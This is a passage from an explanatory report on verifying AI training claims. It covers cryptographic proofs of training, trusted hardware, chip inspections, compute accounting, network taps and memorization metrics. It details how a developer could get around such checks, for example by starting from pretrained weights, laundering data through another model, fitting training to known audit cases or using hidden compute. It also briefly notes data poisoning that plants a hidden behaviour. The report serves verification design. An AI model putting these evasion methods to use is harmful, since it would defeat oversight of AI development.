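Sun and Zhang combine the two steps in their Proof of Training. A trusted body, such as a government agency, checks the proof that the committed data produced the committed weights, then endorses both commitments. After that, authors can ask whether their own works were in the data and check only the short answers.

They tested the answers on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Using a standard 256-bit hash, they needed 147 hashes to prove that ten images were absent and 2,530 to prove that ten others were present. These lengths suggest a tree in which each bit of an image's hash determines whether to go left or right, rather than the sorted list. In such a tree, an absent image leads to an empty branch after about 15 steps, while a present one needs a path of about 250.

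Sun and Zhang report that their method was right every time, compared with at most 63.7 per cent for a leading membership inference attack. The comparison is a little unfair, because the attack uses only the model, whereas the tree only shows what is on a list. The list matches the training data only if the proof of training holds, and they give no measurements for that proof.

Eisenhofer and colleagues apply the same combination to deletion requests in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022). The developer first proves that it trained the model on a dataset D. When someone asks it to delete an item, it updates the model, then proves that it followed the deletion procedure and that the item is not in the new dataset, D′. Because the proof covers the computation itself, the developer can't forge a record to pass off the old model as the updated one. They tested the method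 on linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks. If the novelist asked for her book to be removed, the proof would cover the copy she identified, but not a reformatted copy elsewhere in D′. It also wouldn't show that the developer had stopped using the old model.

### What can still come in from outside

A proof of training covers the computation from the starting weights to the final ones. Any other model the Prover trained before or alongside that computation can still affect the final model through the computation's inputs.

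The easiest way around the proof is still to start from weights already trained on the novel. As with Training Witnesses, the remedy is to generate the starting weights from an agreed random seed or to provide a proof for each earlier model.

The data are harder to control. A developer could train one model on the novel, have it write summaries and imitations, and train a second model on those. The developer could then prove that the novel's file was not in the second dataset, even though much of that dataset was derived from the novel.

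A Prover can also run the training many times and keep the result it likes best. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, warn that a Prover that picks the random seed can bias a model while following the training algorithm exactly. They propose proving instead that the final weights are close to the best possible weights for the committed data. Their method applies to convex problems, such as training logistic regression and some other simple models, where every local minimum of the loss is also the lowest overall.

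This is the only one of these proofs that directly limits the effect of outside training. If the best weights are unique, they depend only on the data, so secretly training on the novel could not have moved the model further than the permitted distance. But one book among millions might move it less than that, and training a large neural network is not a convex problem, so unique best weights are not guaranteed.

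The name "proof of training" can also mislead. Xia and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, shows that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The proof takes about two minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training took, because it does not cover the training. So a model trained on the novel could pass just as easily.

Finally, the developer could train a copy of the model further and sell that copy instead. The developer could rule this out by attaching a proof to each answer that the committed weights produced it. According to Xia and colleagues, one such system takes about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens.

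### How much computation the proofs take

Garg and colleagues described zero-knowledge proofs of training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) and built one for logistic regression. Later systems worked on larger models, but mostly by proving less of the training. Verifiable Fine-Tuning (October 2025) and VeriLoRA (2026) both use low-rank adaptation, in which the developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones.

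| System | What the Prover proves | Model | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | a full training run | logistic regression with 1,024 inputs | about an hour of preparation, then under 10 minutes |
| zkDL (2023) | individual updates | about 10 million weights | under 1 second per update |
| Li and Fan | a series of updates | 12 million weights | 70.1 seconds per update |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | fine-tuning, folded into one certificate | a language model, size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per update |
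| VeriLoRA | individual fine-tuning updates | 3 to 13 billion weights, nearly all fixed | 122 to 249 seconds per update |

The times come from different hardware, models and batch sizes, so they don't show a steady trend. At 70.1 seconds each, 18,000 updates would take about two weeks to prove. The GPT-2 run would take far longer, because the model has ten times as many weights as the one Li and Fan used and each batch held nearly half a million tokens.

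A proof of fine-tuning doesn't help the novelist if the original model was already trained on her book. It would be more useful to a regulator that trusts the original model and wants to know what a company added.

Xia and colleagues ran several of these systems themselves. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving one VeriLoRA update took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the update itself. One reason is that chips designed for AI are fast at low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on large whole numbers. The Prover must also account for every intermediate value, which came to about 2.9 terabytes for a single update of that model. The work fitted on one chip only because the program handled one layer at a time.

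The software can also fail to prove what it should. In a revised version of one published system for proving a model's answers, Xia and colleagues found that they could change the model's weights and the proof would still pass, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study of checks between states, estimates that proving a large training run would multiply the computation by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a three-month run would take about 125,000 years on the same chips.

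### A design for the largest training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this estimate reflects how people build proofs today. In their design, the Prover commits to nearly everything but proves only the parts the Verifier selects.

1. Before training, the Prover publishes a hash that covers its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of the model and the training procedure. The Verifier commits to a secret random seed.
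2. The Verifier picks random documents from the committed dataset. The Prover trains on them for one update and proves that it followed the description.
3. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every update, and the Prover publishes the hashes in a chain. A device on the network cables separately hashes the traffic between machines.
4. Once the chain is fixed, the Verifier reveals its seed, which determines the updates and values to check.
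5. The Prover repeats those calculations and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the hashes and the traffic.

The proofs cover the rounded arithmetic that the chips perform, so the developer doesn't have to train in a special number format. But the random test for matrices no longer works, because rounding can make A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when the Prover's answer is correct. The Verifier instead checks individual values chosen at random. If 1 per cent of the values in a result are false, checking 4,605 values will miss the problem about once in 10²⁰ tries. If only one value in a million is false, the same check will find a false one less than 1 per cent of the time.

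For a run like that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, they estimate the extra work during training would add 2 to 10 per cent to a $100 million budget. Most of this comes from making the chips give exactly repeatable results, which added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent when they measured it on a model with 7 billion weights, using eight chips. The other added costs are estimates. For one common way of splitting a layer across chips, the repeatable settings they tested cut communication speed by at least 64 per cent, and they have only proposed a fix.

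Proving one complete update would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost about $14,000. At that price, proving all of a run's 100,000 updates would cost $1.4 billion. The suggested alternative is to prove ten complete updates and about 10,600 smaller pieces, for roughly $326,000.

The design therefore gives up the main advantage of a full proof of training. If the Verifier checks 1,000 of the 100,000 updates, it has a 1 per cent chance of catching a single false update, the same chance Training Witnesses has when it replays 1 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method is much better suited to enforcing a compute threshold, because a developer that wants to hide a lot of training has to falsify many updates.

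They make a similar calculation for undeclared data. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the recorded inputs will expose it with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

If a developer adds 10 per cent more data, 49 checks give a 99 per cent chance of detecting the addition. The novel added only 0.0015 per cent to the GPT-2 run, so the same chance would require about 310,000 checks. The formula also assumes that the developer records the inputs it used. If the developer records the declared batch instead, these checks will pass, and the Verifier has to catch the false update itself.

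The Prover could also promise that a public classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, will flag no more than a set share of the data as belonging to a category such as exploit code. The Verifier would test a random sample. If it tested 10,000 documents and the classifier flagged none, the true share could still be as high as 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That is 300,000 documents in a dataset of a billion, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to plant a hidden behaviour.

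The network device partly protects this design against outside training. If the developer ran extra updates across several machines, the device would record more exchanges than the declared number of updates requires. However, it can't detect traffic inside a single machine, and one machine is enough to train a small model on a novel. The Prover also doesn't have to prove where its starting weights came from.

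Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward half of an update, which calculates the gradients, in the chips' own arithmetic. Nobody has done this even for a language model with a million weights, and if it is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They also postpone work on reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that send each token through only some of their weights. Many leading models now depend on at least one of these, so three years looks optimistic for a system that could check those models.

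### When the Prover knows the test in advance

A Prover can also design its data to pass the test, even when the proof is sound. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this defeats cryptographic certificates of accuracy, fairness and privacy.

In their main example, an insurance company wants to deny claims, but its model must pass an audit for accuracy. The company sees the audit cases before it commits to a model. It puts them in its training data with the correct answers, surrounds each one with slightly altered copies marked "deny", and trains a decision tree, which makes decisions through a series of yes/no questions. The model gets the audit cases right and denies almost everything else. In one experiment, a model passed an audit that required 99 per cent accuracy but was right less than 30 per cent of the time on new cases.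 A proof of training would not have helped, because the company trained the model exactly as it claimed.

Of the nine published certification schemes examined, three were vulnerable and three more would be if the auditor used public test data. The cryptography in these schemes works, but it certifies a model's results on one set of cases, which the Prover may have known when it chose its training data.

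Their remedy is to have the Prover commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases. The Prover then produces the proof using those cases. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, the chance of a wrong verdict is below one in 1,000. The margin loosens the result, so if the limit is a 5 per cent error rate, a model that passes could have a true rate of up to 9 per cent.

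The same order matters for claims of exclusion. If a regulator publishes its test for exploit code before the developer commits to its data, the developer can run the test itself and reword every document that fails. The classifier in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design has this weakness because it is public and the parties fix it before training. A regulator could keep its classifier secret until the developer has committed to its data. Secrecy helps the novelist less, since her book is already published and a developer can change one character of text in every book it uses without knowing who will ask.

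Luck and colleagues also explain why their remedy doesn't carry over fully to proofs of training. An auditor can draw fresh test cases, but the Prover still chooses the training data. One scheme they studied proves that a developer used a training method that limits how much the model reveals about any one person. A developer can undermine that limit by copying someone's record many times, and the proof will still pass.

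Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records with digital keys, so that the developer could prove that each record came from a different person. Publishers could do something similar for text. The developer would then prove that every document carried a signature from an approved source, and the Verifier would no longer have to search for every forbidden document and its near-copies. This would also keep out imitations written by an unapproved model. The approach would work much better for a developer that trains only on licensed books than for one that trains on the open web, where most text has no such signature. Luck and colleagues leave an efficient version and a proof of its security to future work.

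### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where a program can run without interference from the computer's owner. The chip hashes the program and its data, runs the training, and signs a report linking those hashes to the finished weights. The signing key traces back to the manufacturer, so the Verifier can check the report without seeing the data. If the report includes the root of a sorted Merkle tree, the developer can use the same short proof as before to show that the novel's file is absent.

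This is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip performs the training itself and only has to sign the result. The Future of Life Institute's demonstration with Mithril Security took a similar approach, but only for fine-tuning. But the Verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design. Anyone who extracted the signing key could produce a valid report for a run that never happened.

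That trust is harder to establish between states. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that only a few companies make suitable chips, and a government may not want to rely on a company in a rival country. They estimate that hardware designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. They also say that Nvidia's protected mode on existing chips can't yet continuously hash the traffic between chips in the same machine during a large run.

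Developers can also use trusted hardware only for spot checks. Xia and colleagues describe a system that records commitments during fine-tuning and later repeats a sample of the work inside that hardware. It added 11 to 36 per cent to training time. For a model with 14 billion weights, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Because it checks only a sample, it can miss a small addition to the training data.

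Even when the whole run happens in the protected area, the signed report doesn't cover a copy of the model that the developer trains further on another machine, or on the same one with the protection turned off. To rule that out, the Verifier would have to know what the developer's other chips were doing, or both sides would have to agree to train only in a data centre they jointly trust.

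## Can the compute used in a training run be verified?

A replay or a cryptographic proof covers only the training run that the Prover declares. The Prover could have used its other chips to train a second copy of the model on the novel, or to train an earlier model whose writing went into the declared data. The Verifier can limit how much of this was possible by accounting for the Prover's compute. If the Verifier knows how much work all the Prover's chips could do, and the declared jobs used nearly all of that capacity, the Prover had little left for undeclared training.

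### Counting from the model and from the chips

The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token comes from the arithmetic of an update. To process a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as much work, which adds four more operations. For N weights and D tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the developer also trained it on 10 trillion undeclared tokens, that would add 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

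The Verifier can count the weights in the finished model but can't tell from them how many tokens the model was trained on. The Verifier can check the declared number of tokens against a second count based on the chips used.

An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 10,000 chips take about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Training the model on the declared 15 trillion tokens would take them only 18 days. If the data centre's records show that the chips worked on the run for 29 days, the Prover has to explain the other 11 days.

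The developer could say that the chips averaged 25 per cent of their peak speed instead of 40, in which case training on 15 trillion tokens would take 29 days. To check this, the Verifier needs its own estimate of how efficiently the job should have run. It also needs to know about all the developer's chips, because a cluster of only about 800 H100s, running at 40 per cent of peak for a year, could perform 10^25 operations at a site the Verifier never visits.

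### Snapshots that show what the chips were doing

Shavit designed his 2023 scheme to check what the chips computed as well as how long they ran. It combines snapshots saved on the chips, training transcripts that explain the snapshots, and a register of who owns each chip.

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights across many chips. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments, copies the chip's share of the weights to the Prover's storage, and keeps a hash of the copy. The moments are random so that the Prover can't load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

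The Prover must later supply a transcript that accounts for each snapshot, and the Verifier checks the transcript much as in Proof-of-Training-Data. Once a transcript passes, the Verifier can add up the compute used in that run or check whether its data followed the agreed rules.

Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its security features. Most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide, so Shavit adds inspections. Inspectors examine the chips at the data centre or at a neutral site to which the Prover sends them. The inspectors check each chip's serial number, read its saved hashes and look for signs of tampering.

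In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, which efficient training requires. An international body would start the register at these factories, monitoring production and recording each transfer until a chip reached its final owner. If chips disappeared on the way, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

### How many chips do inspectors need to examine?

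Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a run. Shavit calculates the number they need from these quantities:

- H is the compute limit, in FLOP.
- C is the number of chips the Prover owns, and *a* is the FLOP each can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days, and M is the number of days between rounds of inspection.
- *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
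- *p* is the chance of detection the Verifier wants.

A randomly chosen chip exposes the run if it took part and also saved a snapshot. The chance of that is

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

and the number of chips to inspect in each round is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × M / T

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and the limit is 10^25 FLOP. Shavit assumes that a cheater gets the full peak speed from every chip, and so uses as few chips as possible. A 30-day run then needs about 3,860 chips, or 3.9 per cent of the company's stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the chips in the run will have at least one after 30 days. A randomly chosen chip from the company's stock therefore has a 3.7 per cent chance of exposing the run. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors have to examine 62 chips every 30 days, or about 750 a year.

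Shavit's own figures for the same settings are somewhat higher than the formula's. They show that the work grows with the number of chips and shrinks as the run gets larger.

| Size of the forbidden run | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
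| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | the run would take four years | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also estimates the staff needed to monitor for training runs of about 10^25 FLOP worldwide. He assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors who can each examine 1,000 chips a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Ten times as many chips of the same speed would require ten times as many inspectors.

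A cheat gains little by changing the pace of the run. Using fewer chips for longer gives inspectors more rounds in which to find them, so it lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection. Several companies could each contribute a small share of their chips, so Shavit suggests that an international Verifier treat all the companies as one owner.

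The 90 per cent figure applies only to runs that reach twice the limit. Snapshots from before the limit can't show a violation, since the Prover can say that it stopped there. In the example with 10 trillion undeclared tokens, the run exceeds 10^25 FLOP by only 5 per cent. With 3,860 chips at full speed, the part beyond the limit takes a day and a half, and few chips save a snapshot in that time. The same 62 inspections would have about a 28 per cent chance of detecting the violation. The Verifier can correct for this by setting H at half the legal limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

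### What Shavit left unsolved

The scheme depends on telling a true transcript from a false one. Shavit defined that problem but had no secure solution. The protocol he later wrote with Choi and Duvenaud still misses small additions.

Data-centre chips also do other heavy calculations, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish this work from training. Until someone finds one, owners will have to exempt some chips. The Verifier would then learn only that the monitored chips did no forbidden training. It could press owners to enrol more chips over time.

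The Verifier can't tell from a single snapshot whether it came from a large run or a small one, so the Prover has to keep a transcript for every run that an inspected chip recorded, including minor experiments. By 2023, developers had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features that the scheme requires. Because of these chips and consumer chips, the Verifier can't be sure of detecting runs below a certain size.

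The Prover won't want to show its data and weights to a rival, so Shavit proposes checking transcripts in a small data centre that both sides trust, as Choi and colleagues later do too. The machines would report only whether the transcript passed and would have no permanent storage, so that nothing remains after the check.

The Prover has to trust that the machines won't leak its secrets, and the Verifier has to trust that their results are correct. A neutral third party could run the site, or both sides could oversee it together. Shavit thinks the two sides may need a separate cluster for each type of chip, since replays work best on similar hardware. Later designs differ mainly in how they try to make it easier for both sides to trust the machines.

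### Accounting for chip-hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a limit on large training runs. The first step would be to locate the chips, which inspectors could start doing immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leaves. Newer chips could report their location by measuring how quickly they exchange messages with servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report.

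They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because the chip supply chain has few suppliers, whereas advances in distributed training let many small sites train one model together.

Each data centre would keep a register of its jobs, and the Verifier would check a sample of these jobs by rerunning parts of them. The operator would need to account for only enough hours to show that the rest couldn't add up to a forbidden run.

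A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the Verifier can confirm 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, those hours could supply about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of 10^25. That is reassuring if there is only one data centre, but twenty working together could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month using only their unconfirmed hours. This is why Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

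The Verifier could also make large-scale training impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry questions and answers, but it is too slow for the gradients that chips exchange during training. For a model with 70 billion weights, one full set of gradients at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second takes almost four hours, and a training run needs thousands of such exchanges. The limit is less effective against training methods that compress the gradients or exchange them less often, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification.

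They judge that agreements are probably verifiable even at short notice if governments allow intrusive inspections. Most of the technical methods need years of research first. But they think engineers could probably design and test one version of a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, in under two years and then add it to existing chips. This version is a secure processor that monitors an AI chip from inside a tamper-proof enclosure and can block forbidden work.

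The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) lists a limit on total training FLOP among the rules that such a processor could enforce. It also lists a private check that certain types of training data are not in use, so the same device might eventually help verify claims that data was excluded. The processor only has to count operations to enforce a compute limit, but to enforce a data rule it would have to recognise forbidden text, even when it has been reworded.

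### Six independent layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, divides the problem into checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work. The second task has to cover both spare capacity in known data centres and chips that the Verifier doesn't know exist.

The study proposes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone:

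- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that measure how hard a data centre is working
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by states

If the Prover blames 11 unexplained days on inefficient chips, the Verifier can use power meters to test that explanation. The Verifier replays samples of the declared jobs, adds up how much power they should have used, and compares the total with the meter reading. Chips slowed by waiting for data should draw less power than chips busy with a second job. But the study lists predicting a job's power use and best achievable efficiency as an unsolved research problem. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power readings alone are enough to identify a job if a state is trying to disguise it.

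The three human layers need little new technology and could provide some assurance soon. Their reliability depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, and a large secret training run needs more accomplices than a small one. According to the study, states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The study covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months.

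### Network taps without a shared chip

States may never agree on a chip they both trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to avoid needing one. He argues that totals such as training FLOP aren't enough to catch covert AI development, so the Verifier should be able to identify each job.

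The Verifier would install taps on the cables that connect a group of AI chips to the outside. Each tap copies all the traffic, hashes it, and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the original data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tap in more detail.

The Verifier later picks hashes at random, and the check proceeds in a sealed room inside the Prover's own data centre:

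1. The Prover supplies the data behind the chosen hashes, along with a description of the job that produced them.
2. At least three separate small clusters receive the same data. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
3. Each cluster confirms the hashes, repeats the job and checks it against the rules.
4. If all the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

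Each side has to trust only its own machines. Neither could make the room release a false verdict, because the other side's cluster would produce a different one. Both sides also have to inspect the parts that split and direct the light in the cables, but these contain no processors, and some are little more than fused glass fibres.

A fast AI chip is too complex for even its owner to secure completely, so each cluster pairs it with a much simpler device. The simple device sends the chip the inputs but not the result the Prover claimed, so a compromised chip can't return that result without doing the calculation.

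For a treaty, Cankaya wants equipment that engineers can install within weeks or months and that costs less than 10 per cent, ideally less than 1 per cent, of what the monitored hardware costs. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 per cent to the data centre's upfront cost.

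These links work well for checking a model's answers, because questions and answers pass through them as text. Training is harder to check because most of the traffic stays inside the data centre, where chips exchange enormous quantities of gradients. The Verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one unit and replay what happened inside it, or tap the internal cables and record random samples of the traffic.

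Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, and Cankaya has exactly replayed the calculations that a language model with 4 billion weights made while generating text. Nobody has built the complete system or attacked it in a laboratory. The parties would also need a way to deal with innocent faults, because a hash mismatch could be caused by cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the Verifier accepts innocent explanations too easily, a party that cheated can blame a fault, but false accusations could destroy the agreement.

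| Design | What someone must install | What each side must trust | What exists | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | firmware that saves snapshots, a chip register, a shared cluster | the chips' security, backed by inspections, and the shared cluster | a design, with transcript checks tested on small models | no estimate |
| Scher and Thiergart | cameras and chip registers, later FlexHEG devices or slow links | inspectors, then the devices and a shared data centre | inspections are ready, most other methods are not | inspections at once, one FlexHEG version in under two years before installation, most others in years |
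| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | chip features, taps or sensors, and whistleblower programmes | different things for each layer, so that one failure isn't fatal | human methods have precedents, technical ones need research | some assurance soon from staff, no date for the rest |
| Cankaya | taps and a sealed room with three clusters | its own machines, and simple optical parts that both sides inspect | separate components | weeks or months to install, as a goal |

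The times in the last column are less comparable than they look. Cankaya's figure is a required installation time for equipment that engineers still have to finish, and Scher and Thiergart's two years doesn't include fitting the devices to chips around the world.

### Proofs of compartmentalisation

A treaty might allow a data centre to run finished models for customers but forbid it to train a new frontier model. The Verifier then doesn't need to know everything that happens inside. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a test for this case, based on the argument that running a model is naturally "compartmentalised", whereas frontier training can't be.

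Repeating one training update takes much more new data than repeating one answer. To reproduce an answer from a model with 70 billion weights, an auditor needs the prompt, a modest amount of computation and the model, which stays fixed from one answer to the next. Even a million-token prompt takes up only about 2 megabytes. To reproduce a training update, the auditor needs the weights as the previous update left them. At two bytes each, these take up 140 gigabytes, 70,000 times as much as the prompt.

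A data centre could commit to the models it runs, then show that its work divides into pieces that each need only a small new input and a limited amount of computation. If it were secretly training, each piece would need the weights as changed by the training so far. Supplying those weights would exceed the limit on inputs, and repeating the training from the committed model to recreate them would exceed the limit on computation.

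The paper argues that a data centre couldn't pass such a test while performing a frontier training run, even with a training method invented to evade it. The developer doesn't have to reveal confidential information and can continue serving customers. This makes the approach attractive for an agreement to stop or slow frontier training. However, the test doesn't verify which data went into the model that the data centre committed to at the start.

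It also can't rule out small amounts of new training. Processing a million-token prompt with this model takes about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, at two operations per weight per token. Training it once on the novel takes about 5.5 × 10^16 FLOP, and the novel's text is about 260 kilobytes. Limits that allow the long prompt would therefore also allow training on the novel. The developer would also have to store the changes to the weights to keep what the model learned, but low-rank adaptation can make those changes small.

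Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on the same idea. It proposes dividing chips into small groups and slowing the traffic between them, either to show that frontier training isn't taking place or to make it too expensive. The scheme targets new models at least ten times the size of today's largest, so a developer could train smaller ones without defeating its purpose.

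It is uncertain how strict such measures need to be. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for at least one of three things for confidence that they would slow training substantially: proof that accounts for more than 95 per cent of computation, a wipe of the chips' memory every few minutes, or replays that reduce the room for hidden messages to below 0.01 per cent. It reports no known prototype that achieves any of them. Cankaya estimates that filling a group's working memory with random data and checking it takes tens of minutes, and that its storage drives take hours, which suggests that frequent wipes would be especially hard.

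### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later had 1,324, according to the software blogger Willison. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

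They write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They don't call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The letter is evidence that people who build these systems want verification tools and don't think they have them yet. It doesn't endorse a particular design, and Fortune calls its language slightly vague. It is about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that leads to their successors. A limit on training FLOP would cover only part of that research, because such systems use compute to run experiments and write code as well as to train models. Cankaya's design, which records individual jobs,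 would be better suited to monitoring this work than a count of total operations, but it would require more intrusive equipment.

### How much undeclared training could remain?

When a developer claims to have excluded certain data, compute accounting works best against cheating that requires a second large run, such as training on the novel first to find forging data for a clean run. For the 70-billion-weight model, an extra run of the same length would occupy 10,000 chips for 18 days. The developer would have to declare it, disguise it as other work or run it on chips that the Verifier doesn't know about. The same applies to secretly training a full-sized parent model to write data for the declared one.

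The Verifier can turn unexplained compute into a limit on undeclared data by dividing it by 6N. If the data centre accounts for 95 per cent of its month's compute, about 5 × 10^23 FLOP remain unexplained. For the 70-billion-weight model, that is enough for 1.2 trillion tokens, or more than nine million novels. Even accounting for 99 per cent would leave room for about 250 billion tokens. A regulator could use these figures to show that a developer didn't double its training data, but not to show that the data excluded exploit code.

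This method cannot settle the novelist's case. One chip could train the model on her book in a little over two minutes. To notice that, the Verifier would have to account for the data centre's monthly capacity to within about five parts in a billion. The developer could also copy the model to a machine that nobody monitors. Shavit leaves fine-tuning and other small-scale training out of his scheme because enforcing rules on it through hardware would mean monitoring people's personal computers.

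Scher and Thiergart discuss keeping a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely. If no copy existed elsewhere, any further training would have to happen on monitored chips. Cankaya considers it realistic to cut hidden communication out of a monitored site to below kilobits per second, but not to zero. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out the 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 35 years, while smuggling in the novel would take about 35 minutes.

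## If the data were excluded, did the model fail to learn their content?

Even if a developer could prove that the novel was in none of its training data, its model might still name the murderer. A claim that a model did not learn some content can mean several things:

- No influence: the model would behave the same way if the item had been missing from its training data.
- No knowledge: the model can't state what the item contains.
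- No ability: nobody can get the model to do the task that the item teaches, even with a modest amount of further training.

A model can satisfy one of these and fail another. If a developer trained a model on the novel and a hundred plot summaries, it would have the knowledge to name the murderer, but the novel would have hardly any influence on that answer because the summaries would be enough. If the developer trained on the novel once and on no summaries, the novel might make the model use the word "gaslight" slightly more often without enabling it to answer any questions about the plot.

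Knowing a method is also different from being able to carry it out. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) asked an open Qwen model to count how often a letter occurs in a list of about a dozen words. It was right 27.3 per cent of the time, and 29.8 per cent when they told it to go through the text one character at a time and keep a tally. Fine-tuning it on 39,600 solved examples raised its accuracy to 97.6 per cent.

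Whether the original model lacked the ability to count letters therefore depends on whether 39,600 examples count as modest training. A claim that a model lacks an ability needs to state how much further training it allows. Without that limit, the claim would be false of almost any capable model, since anyone with the weights could train the model on the excluded material.

### Measuring influence with hundreds of models

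*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turns influence into a number by comparing models trained with a text and models trained without it:

mem(x) = average of L(A(S), x) over datasets S that include x − average of L(A(S′), x) over datasets S′ that leave x out

Here A is the training procedure and L(f, x) is the accuracy of a model f on the text x. The averages run over random subsets of one large collection and over the randomness in training. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition and explains that a text counts as memorised only if the difference is large.

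Suppose models trained on a passage from the novel predict 70 per cent of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it predict 64 per cent. The passage's score is the difference, 6 points. Models trained on one copy of a nursery rhyme might predict 95 per cent of its tokens correctly, and models trained without that copy 94 per cent. The rhyme then scores only 1 point, even though all the models can recite it, because other copies remain in the data.

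According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the original experiments used 400 models. Each text was in some of the random subsets and not others, so researchers could use the same models to score many texts. Texts with high scores were generally unconventional ones, such as passages in capital letters, tables and multilingual pages.

A low score does not show that the models failed to learn the content. If each subset holds a random half of the collection, a second edition of the novel will be in about half of the subsets that leave out the first. That lowers the first edition's score, even if the models know the book well. To measure the influence of the novel and everything derived from it, a researcher would have to include or remove them all together.

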